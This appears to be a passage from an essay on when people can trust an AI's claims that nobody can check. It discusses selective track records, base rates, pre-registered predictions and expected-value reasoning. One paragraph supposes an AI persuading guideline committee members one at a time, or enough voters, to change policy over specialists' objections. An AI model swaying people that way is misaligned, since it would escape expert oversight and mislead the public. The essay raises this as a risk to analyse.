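A person can privately move a few points along a scale and drift back later. But when a field accepts a result, its members build on it and teach it, and anyone who finds an error in it has a reason to publish what they found.

As Fok and Weld recount, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found in 1986 that a small group working on mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it. A demonstration requires the group to share a system such as algebra and have enough information to solve the problem. The other members must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the one who has it needs the time, skill and motivation to explain it. Answers to questions of taste or judgement can't be demonstrated in this way, so a group can only try to reach a consensus.

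The Jacobian counterexample met all these conditions. OpenAI's less readable manuscripts only partly met some of them, because few people could tell whether the proofs were correct.

But expert communities also accept claims that nobody has properly checked. Doctors prescribed hormones to protect the heart before any large trial had tested whether they did, and mathematicians believed Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years. Some specialists now assume that new proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct because earlier ones were. Experts usually require a check before they accept a claim that contradicts them, but often skip it when the claim fits what they already believe.

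Persuasion could still influence expert communities indirectly, because committees write medical guidelines and an AI might persuade their members one at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test specialists in their own fields, but they found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue. On diet and public spending, governments can act without the experts' agreement, so an AI that persuaded enough voters might change policy while most specialists still thought the AI was wrong.

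### Right answers that nobody can confirm

If experts demand a check before they change their minds, they will reject some claims that are true. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Most geologists disagreed, partly because he had no convincing explanation of what could move a continent. Most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor produced new evidence.

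Nobody can count how often experts reject a correct claim. Wegener is famous because later evidence, including surveys of the sea floor, showed he was right that continents move. Most other people whose theories geologists rejected in 1912 were probably wrong. A correct claim about the effects of a tax might never get comparable evidence, so no one would learn that the experts had been mistaken.

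### What a record of successes leaves out

A list of an AI's confirmed results can include only claims that somebody was able to check, so even a long list may not be a good reason to trust the AI's other claims.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims that contradict experts, and people can check half of them. The AI is correct on 90% of the checkable claims and 30% of the rest. Once people have checked all they can, the AI has a record of 450 successes and 50 failures. Someone who assumed the 90% rate also applied to the uncheckable claims would expect 450 of those to be correct, but only 150 are. The AI's record would be the same if 80% of the uncheckable claims were correct.

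The true figure is probably lower where checking is hard, because training is weaker there, as Wei's law implies. Even in a field where answers can be checked, published results may overstate how well the AI does. OpenAI's October release, for example, covered only a small fraction of the problems its model had attempted. Even within theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues found it easier to collect suitable problems in some areas, such as quantum field theory, than in others.

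Goldman thought that a verified expert's students would probably be reliable too, because they learn the same facts and methods. That reasoning applies only within one field. Few people would follow a mathematician's advice on eating butter because of the mathematician's theorems, and an AI's proofs are not a much better reason to follow its advice. The proofs show that the AI can reason carefully, but careful reasoning can't supply facts that nobody has collected.

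A more relevant record would come from claims that laypeople can't check now but soon will be able to. An AI could publish its predictions for 50 medical trials before the results appeared, choosing only trials that seemed as likely to succeed as to fail. If it got at least 35 right, luck would be a poor explanation, since coin tosses would do that well only about once in 300 attempts. This would be little evidence of the AI's reliability on questions that no one plans to test, but much better evidence of its reliability in medicine than any number of theorems.

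### Whether to reject what nobody can check

The best argument for rejecting uncheckable claims is that an AI can produce them with almost no effort. It could propose 500 new treatment rules in an afternoon, while a trial with thousands of patients might test one. Suppose 25 of the 500 are right, and a panel of doctors, judging only by plausibility, approves 80% of the good rules and 20% of the bad ones. The panel would approve 20 good rules and 95 bad ones, so more than four-fifths of the approved rules would be wrong. If the AI also argued for its rules, the panel might do worse, since the people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

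If experts deferred to arguments they could not check, they would also encourage developers to build systems that are persuasive rather than correct. Always asking for evidence removes much of that incentive.

On the other hand, rejecting a claim usually means carrying on as before, which is also a decision, and the current practice may have no better support than the AI's proposal. Suppose a rule would save 50 lives a year if the AI is right and cause 5 extra deaths a year if it is wrong. Following it saves lives on average if its chance of being right is above 5/(50 + 5), or about 9%. The rules the panel approved have a 17% chance of being right, so rejecting them all would lead to more deaths on average. If the possible harm were as large as the possible benefit, the chance would have to be above 50%, and doctors would be right to reject the rules.

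Fok and Weld defend a similar principle, that it is appropriate to follow an adviser you can expect to do better than you, even if you can't verify the answer and it later turns out to be wrong. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and has advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, so it would be odd to ignore the AI.

These percentages are hard to know. The 99.999% in that example, like the panel's 17%, has to come from a track record on similar questions, and no such record exists in a field where nothing can be checked. People can choose a high or low number depending on how much they trust the AI, and no evidence will show who is right.

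In medicine, doctors can usually test a claim before they accept or reject it, but the delay can harm patients. If the vasopressin rule had been as good as its developers' figures implied, waiting would have led to 500 more deaths for every 10,000 patients. Since the VASSPR trial, the true number looks far lower, but doctors could not have known this in 2025.
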